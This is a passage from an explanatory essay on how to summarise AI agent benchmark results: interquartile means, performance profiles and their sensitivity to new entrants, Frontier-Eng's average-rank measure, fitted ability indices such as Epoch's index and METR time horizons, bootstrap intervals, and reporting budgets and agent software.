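*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that the median was also unreliable. Its evidence came from Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most papers had trained their agents only three or five times. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known agents 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

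The medians varied so much that estimating them precisely would have taken 50 to 100 runs. They were also biased. The median of one agent, SPR, differed by about 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, and SPR's whole advantage over a rival was only 0.08. Some published progress came from a change in how agents were scored. The reported result for an agent called CURL was its best score during training instead of its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older agent, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL.

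"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. If an agent has normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.3, 2 and 40 on eight games, with one run each, the interquartile mean is the average of 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, which is 0.7.

| | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
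|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The 40 becomes 400 | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The 1.3 becomes 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The interquartile mean excludes the outlier but averages the middle four of the eight results, so it reflects ordinary progress and varies less between sets of runs than the median does.

Discarding the top and bottom quarters of the results can remove important information about optimization tasks. The top quarter may contain a false speedup or the agent's only real discovery, and the bottom quarter contains the tasks on which the agent failed. A grader who has already checked the results has less reason to discard either quarter. The method also needs many tasks or runs, so it isn't suitable for two tasks with one run each.

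Agarwal and colleagues also suggested reporting how far an agent falls short of a threshold. They call this the "optimality gap", but operations researchers use that term for the distance to a proved bound. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains that using Agarwal's measure means assuming that gains beyond the threshold don't matter. The measure therefore has the same weakness as a capped score.

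### Performance profiles

A grader can avoid choosing a mean by showing the whole spread of results. Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced the usual method in their 2002 paper, *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*. They wanted to compare optimization programs without letting a few problems dominate the result.

The first step is to find the best result on each task and calculate how many times worse each agent did. On Task A, Z has the best time, Y takes 1.25 times as long and X takes 2.5 times as long. On Task B, X has the most points, which is 1.05 times Y's total and 1.09 times Z's. The grader then picks a tolerance, counts the share of tasks on which each agent is within that factor of the best, and repeats this for larger and larger tolerances:

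| Within this factor of the best | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best result) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting these as curves gives the *performance profiles*. The left end of a curve shows how often an agent is the best, and the right end shows how often it succeeds at all, since a failed task is never within any factor of the best result. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes this combination of speed and success rate as the method's main advantage. Here the profiles separate X from Z, which pairwise ratings couldn't do. X and Z tie for the most first places, but Z is never far behind on the other tasks.

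MLGym, a 2025 set of 13 AI research tasks, also uses this method. It ranks agents by the area under the curve, which reduces each agent's profile to a single number.

Nicholas Gould and Jennifer Scott pointed out a flaw in 2016. A profile compares every agent with the best one on each task, so a new agent can change the order of the others. Suppose P and Q have attempted three tasks when R arrives:

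| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Within 1.2 times the best, before R | Within 1.2 times the best, after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 67% | 0% |
| Q | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 33% | 33% |
| R | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 25 seconds | | 67% |

Adding R moves P from ahead of Q to behind it, although neither P nor Q has changed, because R did best on exactly the tasks where P used to. To compare P with Q, a reader needs a profile of only those two. This flaw is serious for AI agents because a stronger agent is released every few weeks and could change the order of the earlier ones.

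The version that Agarwal and colleagues recommend doesn't have this problem. It shows the share of runs that exceed each normalized score. Scores are normalized using only the starting solution and the reference, so adding an agent doesn't change the other agents' curves. The curve also continues past 1, so results above the reference stay visible. Some benchmarks publish single points from a curve like this. *AscendGYM*, for example, reports the share of tasks on which an agent's speedup exceeds a chosen value.

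### How Frontier-Eng combines unlike objectives

*Frontier-Eng* has to combine results for encryption speed, factory schedules, the weight of steel towers and the sharpness of optical images. Its developers decided that no rescaling could put these on a common scale without strong assumptions, so they rank the agents on each task and use each agent's *average rank* as the main measure. X, Y and Z would each have an average rank of 2.

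Average rank needs no reference, so it works just as well after agents have passed every expert. But it can't show progress over time, because the average ranks of nine agents always have a mean of 5, however good the agents become.

Average rank can also be unstable. The developers ran GPT-5.4 on all 47 tasks a second time under the same rules and replaced its first results. Its average rank improved from 5.68 to 3.54, moving it from the lower part of the table to first place, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. Since rerunning one model can change its average rank by more than 2, a lead of 0.09 is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

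The developers add performance profiles to recover the margins. Some tasks have negative scores because the agent has to minimize something, and ratios of negative numbers make no sense here. So the developers subtract the worst agent's score on each task and add 1, which gives the worst agent a score of 1 and the others more. On these shifted scores, GPT-5.4 was the best on 24 of the 47 tasks and within a factor of 1.1 of the best on 33.

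The added 1 makes the profile depend on the units. The sales program's times would enter as scores of −50, −25 and −20 seconds, which become 1, 26 and 31. The best shifted score is then 31 times X's and 1.19 times Y's. If the company had recorded minutes, the shifted scores would be 1, 1.42 and 1.5, and the factors would shrink to 1.5 and 1.06. Y would then count as within a factor of 1.1 of the best, even though its program had not changed. On tasks whose scores all lie between 0 and 1, no agent can be more than a factor of 2 behind. Only the share of tasks on which an agent is the best does not depend on the units. Dividing each agent's gain by a fixed reference gain would remove the units, but the developers would then need the references they had wanted to avoid.

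They also report how often an agent improves on the starting solution at all. This rate is a useful check on reliability, but it reaches 100% long before agents' solutions are as good as they could be.

### One ability number for many benchmarks

Averages require every agent to attempt the same tasks. A fitted index doesn't. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assuming that

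expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A computer estimates an overall score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce all the published scores. Because the estimates account for difficulty, a model gains little from doing well on easy benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks.

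The curve runs from 0 to 1 and cannot represent a result above the reference. Agent Y's 1.50 on the sales program could count only as a pass or a capped score. The index can rise past human level, but only if there are harder benchmarks for models to do well on.

As with pairwise ratings, small differences in score near the top of the curve become large differences in estimated capability, and a perfect score gives an infinite estimate. Going from 99% to 99.5% raises the estimate as much as going from 50% to 67%, yet a few faulty questions could account for that half-point difference. A Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible capabilities and narrows it with the data, gives a finite estimate even for a perfect score and shows how uncertain it is. Epoch AI has moved its index to such a model. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change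 gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch AI compare models directly.

METR's time horizon also fits one number per model to results on many tasks, measuring each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that measure on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Tasks that took people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

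A grader with measured results could fit an index that has no ceiling:

log speedup = *a* × *C* − *D* + noise

The human expert would be treated as another participant with an estimated ability, and an agent's ability could exceed the expert's by any amount. The formula still assumes that one ability explains performance on every task. X, Y and Z finish in opposite orders on their two tasks, so the best fit might give one task a negative slope and count a poor contest entry as evidence of high ability. A grader can force the slopes to be positive, but then a single number can't describe how these agents performed on both tasks.

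### What to publish beside the single number

Publishing the raw results for every task lets readers apply their own weights. A company that only wants faster programs can ignore Task B, and anyone who prefers a different mean or reference can recalculate the ranking. The grader should choose the main formula, along with the other rules, before seeing the results.

The score also needs a range of uncertainty, which a grader can estimate by *bootstrapping*. For a benchmark of 32 tasks, a computer draws 32 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two agents' scores. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the range, which shows how much the result depends on the selection of tasks. The computer should use the same draw for both agents, because tasks that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

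*Accelerate Bench* does this for its leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.1 to 18.2. Below those two, the intervals don't separate any agent from the next one down. Even these comparisons assume that the 32 tasks resemble the work a reader cares about.

Agarwal and colleagues use a different version, which keeps the tasks fixed and redraws the runs within each one. It estimates how much the score would change if the same agents tried the same tasks again. It needs several runs per task, and with only three it underestimates the uncertainty. *Accelerate Bench* ran two agents three times each, and the standard deviations of their overall scores across runs were 2.5 and 4.4 points.

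The grader should also publish the budget. Ma and colleagues allowed three hours and 100 actions per task, *Accelerate Bench* allows eight hours, and *Frontier-Eng* allowed 100 attempts in its comparison of models. The grader should also name the software each model worked in. On *Accelerate Bench*, OpenAI's models worked in Codex and all the others in Claude Code, so the leaderboard compares combinations of model and software.
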